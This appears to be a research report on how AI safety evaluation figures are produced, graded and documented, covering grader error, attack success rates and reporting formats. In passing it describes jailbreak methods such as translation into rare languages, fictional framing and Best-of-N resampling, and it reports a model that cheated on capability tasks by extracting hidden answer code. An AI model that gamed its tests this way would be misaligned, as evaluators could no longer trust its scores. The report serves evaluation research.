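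A record also has to account for runs that never finished. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy. AISI counted only the other 11, all successes. Leaving out the interrupted run seems right because the fault had nothing to do with the model, but counting it as a failure would have lowered the success rate from 100% to 92%. The choice could matter much more in a test where many runs crash.

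The test environment also needs a version number. Zero Energy's computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI plans to correct this in the next version. A rerun on the corrected network would be a harder test, so checking the December result would require a stored copy of the uncorrected network.

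Live websites are harder to preserve. Pages change or disappear, search engines reorder their results, and someone may post the answers to the test. A model that searches the web in March and again in June may therefore take two different tests, even with identical settings.

According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic reports that it used a fixed index of about 100,000 human-verified web documents to make one evaluation reproducible. The model searches the index instead of the live web, so a later run can draw on the same pages. A checker still needs a copy of the index and the same search software, because different software could rank the pages differently.

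A fixed index works well for testing whether a model reports its sources honestly, but it is less suitable for testing how the model handles whatever it finds online, because it contains no scams or attacks devised after the collection date.

### Same settings, different outputs

Even with everything in the table held constant, a model can give different answers to the same request. The simplest cause is random sampling. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software draws one. A fixed random seed makes the draws repeatable as long as the probabilities stay the same.

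A model's answers may not be exactly the same each time a test is run. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 0.2 and then adding 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 to 0.3 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.6. A large model performs billions of these operations for each token. To save time, servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the chips divide up the sums.

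The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless. But if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, even at a temperature of zero. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice, so the same request can get one answer on a quiet server and another on a busy one.

For a thousand short requests, most of these changes should affect the wording but not the verdicts. Long tasks leave more room for runs to diverge, because one different command early on changes the input to every later step. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy cost about $50, while its median run took almost three times as long and cost $168. Runs behind the same success rate can therefore differ widely, though these numbers combine every source of variation and don't show how much came from sampling and how much from rounding.

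Developers disclose this variation unevenly. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for Astra's results on fixed jailbreak prompts, but for the safe completion rates it says only that evaluations are "subject to some variation", so a reader can't tell whether a one-point improvement reflects a real change or only that variation.

A developer can also change a model without announcing it, for example by revising the hidden instructions, the filters or the software that runs it. A checker who then gets a different score can't tell whether the original score was wrong or the system has changed. A fixed version identifier helps if the developer keeps the system behind it unchanged, though proving which model produced an answer is a separate problem. Once a developer retires a version, outsiders can't rerun its tests. Some versions were never available to them, including the configurations of Mythos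 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that AISI tested in July, which were not on sale.

### What can be fixed and what has to be measured

Testers can remove most differences in the set-up by saving the system prompt, harness, limits and filter settings, and by replacing live websites with stored copies. The developer can keep the tested version of the model available to checkers. Whoever runs the servers can remove most of the rounding differences by using software that performs the sums in the same order whatever the batch size, though this usually slows the model down.

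Removing random sampling can make a figure less informative. A fixed seed lets a checker reproduce one set of answers, but users will get different ones. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 200 attempts, a single run will probably miss them, and repeating it with the same seed will miss them again. Estimating the rate requires many runs with different seeds. For claims about the live web, runs on several dates would likewise show how much the result depends on the day.

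How many runs a test needs depends on the claim. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are strong evidence that it can break into that network, but weak evidence that it always will. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough, which saves money on long runs.

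A developer that repeats a test should publish the spread as well as the best result. ARC Prize's six adapter scores for Astra, one for each reasoning-effort setting, range from 96.7% to 99.9% and average 98.3%. The 99.9%, which made the news, came from the third-highest setting. The highest setting scored 98.6%, so luck may have contributed to the 99.9%.

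## How scoring turns outputs into a figure

When a test run ends, the developer has a log of outputs but no safety figure. Someone still has to decide which outputs count as unsafe, what to do about runs that broke down, and how to combine the verdicts. In the invented example, a grader marked 12 of 1,000 outputs unsafe, and the developer published a safe rate of 98.8%. For the same outputs, other defensible choices would have given figures as different as 92.8% and 99.1%.

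### From an output to a verdict

The simplest grader is a program that searches each response for phrases on a list, such as "I cannot". It counts a response containing any of them as a refusal and every other response as a successful attack. Keyword matching gives the same results every time, but it only checks whether the listed phrases are present. Researchers also use classifiers trained on human judgements, or ask a language model to grade each response against written instructions.

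Under StrongREJECT, a common set of grading instructions, the grader judges whether a response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. A refusal scores 0. For any other response, the grader rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, adds the two ratings, subtracts 2 and divides by 8, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Someone then has to choose the cut-off for a successful attack. A response rated 3 on both scales scores exactly 0.5, so it counts as a failure if the rule is "more than 0.5" and a success if the rule is "0.5 or more". A checker needs the exact rule to repeat the original scoring.

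The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests. One method translates each request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the answer back. Of this method's 150 cases, keyword matching counted 144 as successes (96.0%), a trained classifier 94 (62.7%), and a language model following StrongREJECT 4 (2.7%).

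The researchers read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts them as successful attacks, although they are useless to an attacker.

The language model sometimes counted more successes than the classifier, though. For an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the language model found 56 successes in 150 cases and the classifier found none. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the individual responses, so they don't claim to know which grader was right. Their test was also small, and two of its three models are now years old.

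### How often graders are wrong

To find out which grader is right, someone has to compare the graders' verdicts with human ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated graders this way on two collections of 400 and 330 human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on one collection and 95.2% on the other.

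Accuracy can make a grader look better than it is. On the second collection, a grader called JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it marked as successful attacks had the same human label. Only 73 of the 330 responses were successful attacks, so a grader that never flagged anything would have been 78% accurate. In a test where 1% of outputs are unsafe, that grader would be 99% accurate while missing every unsafe output.

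*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated graders with 6,642 human labels on responses that several attacks drew from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders did only slightly better than chance on average. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, was 88.3% accurate on the first collection in Mu's comparison, but its accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* fell as low as 45% for one model.

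Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels only for responses that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. That removed the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, and left many borderline cases and false alarms. People judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its counts are clear.) The human labellers also counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would not have worked, whereas some graders look for usable help.

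Using several graders doesn't necessarily solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong by the human standard, presumably because they share the same weaknesses.

The human labels contain errors too. Three people labelled each response in Mu's first collection, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. That is good but not perfect, so a grader can't be expected to match the labels every time. Mu also chose to count responses that people called "partially successful" as successes. Counting them as failures would have changed every grader's accuracy on that collection, even though the responses were the same.

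### What grader error does to the rate

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of truly unsafe outputs that it marks unsafe. Its specificity, *c*, is the share of truly safe outputs that it marks safe. Let π be the true unsafe rate and *q* the rate that the grader reports. Unsafe outputs make up a share π of the total, and the grader catches a share *s* of them, which adds π*s* to the reported rate. Safe outputs make up the other 1 − π, and the grader wrongly flags a share 1 − *c* of them. Together these give

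q = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)

and solving for the true rate gives

π = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common something is from the results of an imperfect test.

In the invented example, the grader flags 12 of 1,000 outputs, so *q* is 1.2%. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995, the true rate is about 0.9%. About 7 of the 12 flagged outputs are unsafe and 5 are false alarms, and the grader has missed about 2 more unsafe outputs. If instead the grader never raises a false alarm but catches only 60% of unsafe outputs, the true rate is 2.0%, and the grader has missed 8 of the 20 unsafe outputs. Both graders flag 12 outputs, so a reader can't tell from the card which case applies.

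When unsafe outputs are rare, small changes in specificity greatly affect the measured unsafe rate, because most outputs are safe and could be wrongly flagged. JADES, the best grader in Mu's comparison, wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks in one collection and 3.9% in the other. At 3.9%, it would flag 39 of 1,000 outputs from a perfectly safe model, more than three times the 12 in the example. Correcting the example's figure with that error rate would give a negative unsafe rate, which is impossible.

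This happens because a grader's error rates depend on what it is grading. The same grader would probably make far fewer false alarms in the example, where most of the thousand outputs would be refusals, than on Mu's second collection, which leaves refusals out. A developer therefore can't assume that a specificity from a published comparison applies to its own outputs.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also labelled, and using them to correct the figure. This works well for common failures but requires many labels for rare ones. If people check 200 safe outputs and find that the grader wrongly flagged one, the estimated specificity is 0.995. But the false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2.8%, and at 1.2% or more, all 12 flags could be false.

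For a figure this low, it may be easier for people to read all 12 flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest. If they read 300 of the 988 outputs marked safe and found none unsafe, as many as eight unsafe outputs could remain among the other 688.

The correction also fails when the grader is weak. Its denominator, *s* + *c* − 1, is zero for a grader that guesses. If the denominator is 0.1, any error in the reported rate becomes ten times larger. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that comparisons between models are especially unreliable. On a set of biology exam questions, one grader's denominator was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Using a single calibration for two models can reverse their order. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected result ranked the less accurate model higher, with high confidence.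 To avoid this, a developer has to label some outputs from each model, which removes much of the saving from automated grading.

### Rescoring with a new grader

Developers replace their graders as better ones appear, which can change a model's safety score even if the model stays the same. Suppose 2.0% of a model's outputs are unsafe, and neither the old grader nor the new one raises false alarms. If the old grader has a sensitivity of 0.60 and the new one has a sensitivity of 0.95, the reported rate of unsafe outputs rises from 1.2% to 1.9%. Someone comparing the system cards from before and after the switch would think the model had become much less safe.

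OpenAI warns against comparing scores across cards, and one reason it gives is that graders change. If the developer has kept the old outputs, it can run the new grader on them and publish both scores. Because the outputs are the same, any difference between the scores must come from the grading.

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) gives an example of how large that difference can be. Four models answered medical questions, many with important details missing, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told them to list the missing evidence and avoid definite conclusions without it. When a small OpenAI model graded the answers, the share of unsafe, overconfident ones fell from 49.3% to 24.7%. The share fell by only 13.1 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers against the same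 rules.

Three doctors reviewed some of the answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. The OpenAI grader had flagged every answer the doctors considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered acceptable (a specificity of 0.55). At that specificity, it would have flagged about 45% of the full set even if none of the answers were unsafe, yet it flagged only 24.7%. This is probably because two of the doctors' three review sets deliberately included many difficult or disputed answers, so the 0.55 doesn't apply to the full set. Afrasyab sensibly treats the improvement as evidence of the direction of the change, not as a precise rate.

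*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) treats any change of grader as a change of measuring instrument. In its tests on eight Norwegian safety scenarios, the smallest grader marked 44% of serious failures as minor or as passes, while two larger graders did so about 10% of the time. These rates were measured against the grades of a more powerful model, not of people, and even that model was inconsistent on 4% of serious cases when it graded them again. Good graders still disagreed about absolute scores, but mostly by a single step on the severity scale, and they tended to rank the models in the same order. It is therefore usually easier to defend a claim that one model is safer than another, when the same grader scores both, than a claim that either is safe 98.8% of the time.

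### Outputs that don't fit the rule

Some runs produce nothing to grade. In the earlier example, counting software errors as safe was a plain mistake, but there is often no obviously correct rule for timeouts, in which the model runs out of time before finishing. Suppose 60 of the 988 outputs that the developer counted as safe were timeouts. The unsafe rate stays at 1.2% if the developer leaves them as safe, but becomes 1.3% (12 in 940) if it drops them and 7.2% (72 in 1,000) if it counts them as unsafe.

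Dropping the unfinished outputs assumes that they would have been unsafe about as often as the finished ones. Refusals are usually short, while detailed instructions take longer to write, so the timeouts may include many cases in which the model had started to comply. If half of the 60 timeouts would have been unsafe, the true figure would be 42 in 1,000, or 4.2%. The developer could run those requests again with a longer limit. If it can't, it should at least publish the number of timeouts so that readers can work out the range.

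A run can also end in a way the scoring rule doesn't cover. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had this problem in June 2026 when it tested the capability, not the safety, of GPT-5.6 Sol. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that the model completes half the time. According to METR (2026), Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

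| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The runs were the same in all three cases, yet the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

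The usual rule is reasonable because a customer who needs working software gains nothing from a program that finds the answer key. But the rule can understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly. A reader concerned about safety might care more about how often the model cheated, which none of the three estimates measures.

### Averages and chance

Once every output has a verdict, the developer has to combine them. Suppose 900 of the thousand requests are for insults and 100 are for help with weapons, and all 12 unsafe outputs come from the weapons group. The overall safe rate is 98.8%, although the model failed on 12% of the weapons requests. If the developer calculates a rate for each group and averages those, the result is 94.0%. Both calculations are correct, but a developer who gives only the average in the card should state which one they used.

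Averages of graded scores hide failures. Gautam and colleagues rate each scenario from 0, the worst failure, to 4, a perfect result, and convert the average to a 100-point scale. A model that gets nine 4s and one 0 scores 90, and so does a model that gets six 4s and four 3s. They therefore report the share of worst-case failures separately.

Chance also affects the count, so a rerun could give a different one. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For 12 unsafe outputs in 1,000, the Wilson interval, a standard method, gives about 0.7% to 2.1% at the 95% level. The corresponding interval for the safe rate is about 97.9% to 99.3%.

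The simpler method taught in many introductory courses gives 0.5% to 1.9% here, which is close enough for most purposes. It fails when a test finds no unsafe outputs, because it then gives a range of 0% to 0%. For 0 unsafe outputs in 1,000, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 0.4%.

The interval assumes that the requests are independent and drawn at random from the kind of traffic the claim is about. Safety tests often break both assumptions. If the developer wrote 100 requests and reworded each one ten times, and the ten versions nearly always get the same verdict, the test contains about as much information as 100 requests, and the interval widens to roughly 0.2% to 5.8%. If the developer chose unusually hard requests, as OpenAI did for Astra, the interval applies only to hard requests. The interval also assumes that every verdict is correct, so a very large test with a biased grader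 can produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

### Several attempts at the same request

The attack success rate is either the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour or the share of targets for which at least one of several attempts does. The two versions can differ greatly, and the second matters because attackers rarely give up after one refusal. If each attempt has an independent 1.2% chance of success, the chance that *K* attempts all fail is 0.988 to the power *K*. At least one attempt therefore succeeds about 11% of the time with 10 attempts and about 70% of the time with 100.

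These numbers assume that every request has the same 1.2% chance of failure and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. If the model instead always failed on the same 12 requests and never on the other 988, its rate would stay at 1.2% after any number of attempts. The published figure fits both cases equally well. If an attacker only repeats the same requests, 70% is the highest possible rate, because any variation in the chance of failure between requests lowers it. An attacker who learns from each refusal could exceed 70%.

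In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, collecting more responses to each request greatly increased the number of successes. When they sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 once each, without any jailbreak, all three graders found no successes. When they later collected 100 responses to each request, keyword matching counted all 50 requests as successes, and the language model following StrongREJECT counted half of them. Keyword matching is clearly too generous here, because some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

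More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of safe outputs and its errors are independent. With 100 attempts per request, it will flag at least one output for about 39% of requests, even if every output is safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this in Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They suggest collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

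OpenAI's card for Astra counts successes in two ways. For attacks hidden in material the model reads, OpenAI averages over individual queries. For jailbreaks spread over a conversation, it counts a success only if the model resists all *n* attempts. A robust model could score 99% by the first method and much lower by the second.

### When two attack success rates measure different things

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. The paper uses the analogy of a new drug with 65% of patients alive after two years and an old one with 40% alive after three. Those figures wouldn't show that the new drug was better, and a larger trial wouldn't help, because the two percentages measure survival over different periods.

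A comparison of reported rates is meaningful only if the quantities researchers are trying to estimate are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Confidence intervals account for chance, but they don't show that either condition is met.

One study reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a well-known rival. The new attack tried 49 combinations of sampling settings and collected 8 responses with each, so it had 392 chances per request, while the rival had one. A request with only a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The new attack may still be better, but readers can't tell from these two percentages.

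Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the study. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at around 20% with most sampling settings and changed only at the highest temperatures. The rate for the best of 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures gave more requests a small chance of success but lowered the chance for others. This left the average nearly unchanged but helps an attacker who can keep trying. In another test, they sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The graders differed, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but an elaborate jailbreak should at least have to do better than repeating the original request.

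Two rates can count the same thing and still mislead if the requests are poor. One collection of supposedly harmful requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Researchers checked the collection's ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's rules and judged that answering would clearly violate the rules in only one case. A high "attack success rate" on such requests could mean only that the model gave ordinary help.

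Grader error can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. For the first model, the grader correctly flags 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, giving a measured success rate of 46%. For the second, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, giving a rate of 60%. The second model appears much less safe, and reporting the grader's overall accuracy for each model would not reveal the error. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the grader's error rates separately for each model and attack.

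They don't object to tests that only look for examples of failure, since one working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, whatever the success rate. It is also fine to give an attack 392 attempts, because real attackers can keep trying, as long as the attack it is compared with gets a similar chance.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the number of attempts can matter. On one model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat a science-fiction attack by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 responses and the science-fiction attack only one. When both were limited to five responses, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

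Such a comparison is often impossible to repair afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. A checker can recompute the success rate for one attempt, ten or a hundred if the log contains a verdict for every attempt, but can't work out how often a single attempt would have worked if the log records only whether each request eventually succeeded.

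## Reporting formats that describe how a figure was produced

A reader can't tell from "98.8% safe" which grader marked the outputs, how the developer treated timeouts, or how many attempts each request got. Several groups have proposed standard forms for recording these details. The three well-developed ones are STREAM, Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards. A completed form makes a figure much easier to interpret, but usually doesn't contain enough information to recompute it. The main exception is Every Eval Ever when a contributor attaches an optional file of item-by-item results.

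### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The developer addresses them in prose in its system card, with help from any outside testers it hired. There is a three-page template but no machine-readable format.

Three criteria cover the danger the test is about, including which scores would show that the model has or lacks a worrying ability. Nine cover the questions and the grading. Three cover the model version and how testers got the best performance out of it, and another three cover the results and their uncertainty. Five cover the comparison with human experts or another baseline. The last five cover interpretation. For example, the developer should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and how long its staff had to study the results before release.

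Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and further requirements for a full point. On one criterion, a developer can earn half a point by listing its prompting methods and tools, but it must add details such as the temperature and token limit to earn the full point.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer that used an automated grader without ever comparing it with human graders can still earn full credit by saying so and briefly explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report could meet the standard even if its tests were badly flawed, as long as readers could see the flaws.

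These formats also count only what appears in the system card itself. This stops a developer from leaving an important comparison in another paper that few readers will open. But a developer also gets no credit for linking to its stored results, even though the link would help someone checking the figures more than another paragraph of description would.

### Every Eval Ever

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the second format, a standard machine-readable file for one test run. The file is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The files go into a public database on Hugging Face and may come from the developer, an outside tester, or a volunteer copying scores from a research paper.

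A record has up to five blocks of information:

- **Source:** who ran the test, and whether the contributor has the run itself or copied the result from a document.
- **Model:** its name, and the online service or local software that ran it.
- **Settings:** the temperature, number of samples and similar choices.
- **Results:** each score, its possible range, and whether a lower score is better.
- **Items:** an optional second file with a line for each test item.

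Safety figures need the note on whether lower is better. One developer may report that 1.2% of outputs were unsafe and another that 98.8% were safe, and software that compared the two numbers without the note would rank the models incorrectly.

Contributors have to supply very little. They must give the date they created the record, but the test date and settings are optional. Batzner and colleagues chose this because a stricter format would exclude most existing results. As a result, a record can pass the automatic checks and still lack nearly everything needed for a rerun. On average across the database's 31 source formats, weighted equally, 23% of records included a temperature. The service or platform that ran the model was unknown or missing in 98% of all records.

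The database keeps conflicting results side by side. Different sources had reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The scores differed because the sources used different harnesses, so both are valid records. A reader can see the difference in set-up instead of guessing which number is wrong.

The optional item file can hold each item's prompt, output, score and any tool calls. The main record gives the file's location, a hash and the number of rows. A reader can use the file to recount the verdicts.

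Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM and compared the results item by item with the official ones. On one reasoning test, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another test, the two runs had no items in common because the data software had changed the order of the rows. Both runs used the same recipe, so a description of it would not have revealed the mismatch. The item files did, although the team notes that such files can't always identify the cause.

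### One score through the five levels of Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues used to count missing settings, presents Every Eval Ever's records to readers. Both projects come from the EvalEval Coalition. Software fills in most of each card by combining the run data with descriptions of the benchmark and the model.

Reuel and colleagues replace the usual model, benchmark and score with a path through five levels. Their example is a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a capability test.

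| Level | What it identifies | Entry for GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of that test | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the score is for MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the larger MATH collection, and that it comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from many developers. Someone who finds a different "MATH score" for GPT-5 can check whether the two numbers come from the same test.

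But a reader can't derive 0.994 from the path. If the model attempted all 500 problems once, it got 497 right, but the split may contain fewer problems, or the score may be an average over several runs. A checker would need the answers and the marks to find out, and the five labels don't include them.

For safety figures, the split is often the most useful level. In the earlier invented example, a model that was safe on 98.8% of all requests failed on 12% of the requests for help with weapons. A reader would see that failure rate only if the path continued past "harmful requests, safe rate" to the "weapons" split.

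### The four signals

Each card also has four signals about the quality of the evidence. The reproducibility signal flags results that lack any of the basic rerun settings counted earlier. On the project's website, the EvalEval Coalition now asks developers for a longer list, including the reasoning budget, the harness version, the number of attempts and how the system handles long contexts. Asking about long contexts is sensible because differences in memory accounted for most of the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

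The completeness signal is the share of 28 fields that are filled in. These fields include the benchmark's purpose, scoring rules and known limitations. The median benchmark in the collection has a score of 10.7%. A high score wouldn't prove much, because the software only checks whether a field is filled in, not whether the entry is right.

The provenance signal shows whether the result came from the developer or an independent party, and which kinds of risk the benchmark relates to. It relies on the source's own account of its relationship to the developer. The comparability signal flags scores that differ by more than 5% between set-ups or organisations and lists the settings that differ.

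The cards give no overall grade. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* warns that they don't certify a model as safe or replace an audit, and that a blank means only that nobody reported the information. The guide's example of a responsible statement is that a given percentage of a model's results are fully documented as of a given date, which is a modest claim but one a regulator could defend.

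### Other formats

EvalCards, despite the name, is a separate and earlier proposal. Like Audit Cards and Eval Factsheets, it is mainly a document for people to write and read. Audit Cards concentrate on the circumstances of a test, such as the computing power and data the testers had and whether anyone reviewed their work. Eval Factsheets describe the evaluation method, so the test's designer is the natural person to fill one in. Reuel and colleagues judge that each of the three covers part of what a report should contain and that none defines a format for storing run data. They chose the criteria for this comparison, and their own project is the only one of the 16 formats to get full marks on all of them.

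Red Hat, a business software company, has proposed machine-readable system cards that cover a whole AI product. The cards would assign identifiers to known hazards and record fixes, an approach borrowed from how software companies track security flaws. This would help a customer find out whether a known problem affects its product, which is a different task from checking a refusal rate.

The three main formats compare as follows.

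| | STREAM | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who fills it in | The developer and its outside testers | Any contributor, often with conversion software | Mostly software, from existing records |
| Can software read it? | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
| Settings | Detailed settings needed for full credit | Optional | Shown, with a warning if basic ones are missing |
| Item-level outputs | One example question and answer | Optional file | Left to the underlying records |
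| Grader | Identity, method and agreement with other graders | Included if the test log has it | Shown if the source has it |
| Evaluator identity | Who wrote the answer key and graded the answers | Developer, independent party or contributor | Developer or independent party |
| Links to files | None needed | Location and hash of any item file | The document that reported the score |

### Why a complete form is not enough

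Suppose the developer in the invented example fills in every field honestly but hasn't noticed that its scoring code counted 200 crashed requests as safe. The form will contain the wrong figure, even though every description around it may be accurate.

A detailed form does allow some consistency checks. McCaslin and colleagues provide model answers for an invented AI system with a mean score of 47.3% and a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. One model answer attributes the score to ten full runs of the test, while a table elsewhere lists it as the "mean of 5 runs". With the stated standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points, ten runs would give an interval of about 42.2% to 52.4%, and five would give about 40.1% to 54.5%, so ten fits much better. Perhaps each of the ten runs also averaged five answers per question. A reader can notice the discrepancy and make a good guess at the explanation,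 but would need the run records to confirm it.

Even an item file can be misleading if software has converted it from another format. The converter that Batzner and colleagues built for lm-eval-harness, a widely used testing program, assigns a score of zero and the label "incorrect" to any item without a numeric score in the log. In a test where 1 means safe and 0 means unsafe, an ungraded output would look like a safety failure. Someone recounting the converted file could get a different figure from the developer's even though the developer had counted correctly, and would need the original log to identify the ungraded items.

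Outsiders cannot replicate some results however good the form is, as Simula found with Anthropic's card. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that this applies even to highly detailed reports.

### Extra work, and whether software can do it

The usual objection to these formats is that they create paperwork that people don't complete. Safety teams often write system cards under severe time pressure, and the card already covers much of what a new form would. Reuel and colleagues share this worry, noting that filling in forms by hand duplicates work and that developers have not widely adopted such documentation in the past.

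Evaluation Cards' own results support the objection. One field that depends entirely on voluntary disclosure, which records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, was empty throughout the collection. The field for a link to a preregistration, a plan that testers publish before they run a test, was also empty throughout.

McCaslin and colleagues reply that developers can answer many of the criteria well in a few sentences, and that a template might save time. That seems right for the number of questions or the name of the grader, but less convincing for the full set applied separately to every test in a long card.

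Software can extract many of the fields. Every Eval Ever has converters for HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, which is AISI's testing software. An Inspect log can record the model, temperature, tools, run limits, grader's instructions and result for each item. A tester who has the log can therefore produce a fairly full record without retyping any of it.

Extraction works much less well after publication. If a developer leaves the temperature out of a PDF, no converter can recover it, which is why the completeness scores are so low even though software does most of the extraction. Automated extraction saves the developer the work of filling in the form, but the developer still has to be willing to release the log, or at least the settings in it.

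Software also can't supply judgements that nobody has written down. A test log won't contain the score that would have ruled out a danger, or a disagreement among staff about what the results meant. A person has to fill in these parts of STREAM, and they may matter more to a decision about releasing a model than the temperature setting does.

Sharing records partly makes up for the work it takes, because others don't have to pay to rerun the tests. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their database would cost about $221,000 at a mid-range model's prices and $368,000 at a more expensive model's. They assume short answers and 1,000 items per test, so long tasks with tools would cost far more.

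### Adoption by late 2026

Every Eval Ever has by far the most data. On 4 May 2026 its database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. These numbers reflect how much data has been collected more than how widely the format has been adopted, because a model can appear in the database without its developer submitting anything. About 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and another 12% came from Hugging Face.

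The list of source organisations attributes 108 runs, or 0.05% of the total, to Google DeepMind and doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Even those 108 runs may have come from a public leaderboard that a volunteer converted. The format has an option for private datasets, so OpenAI could enter Astra's safe completion rate and its settings without publishing any prompts.

Evaluation Cards runs as a public website, and developers can host its open code themselves. Reuel and colleagues say integration with Hugging Face is under way. So far, the project has changed what developers disclose only a little, if at all. According to the EvalEval Coalition, only about 3% of scores have complete set-up documentation. The coalition's guide shows a model with full documentation for 14 of 39 results, well above that average.

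It is unclear whether any developer has used STREAM to write a system card. The three reports that Reed and colleagues graded came out before the checklist, so they are not evidence either way. SecureBio, an outside tester with two staff members who helped write STREAM, says it follows a different standard, AEF-1, in its assessments, though it could use both. Counting the cards that cite STREAM would also miss any developers that improved their reporting because of it but didn't mention it.

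## Linking a published figure to the records behind it

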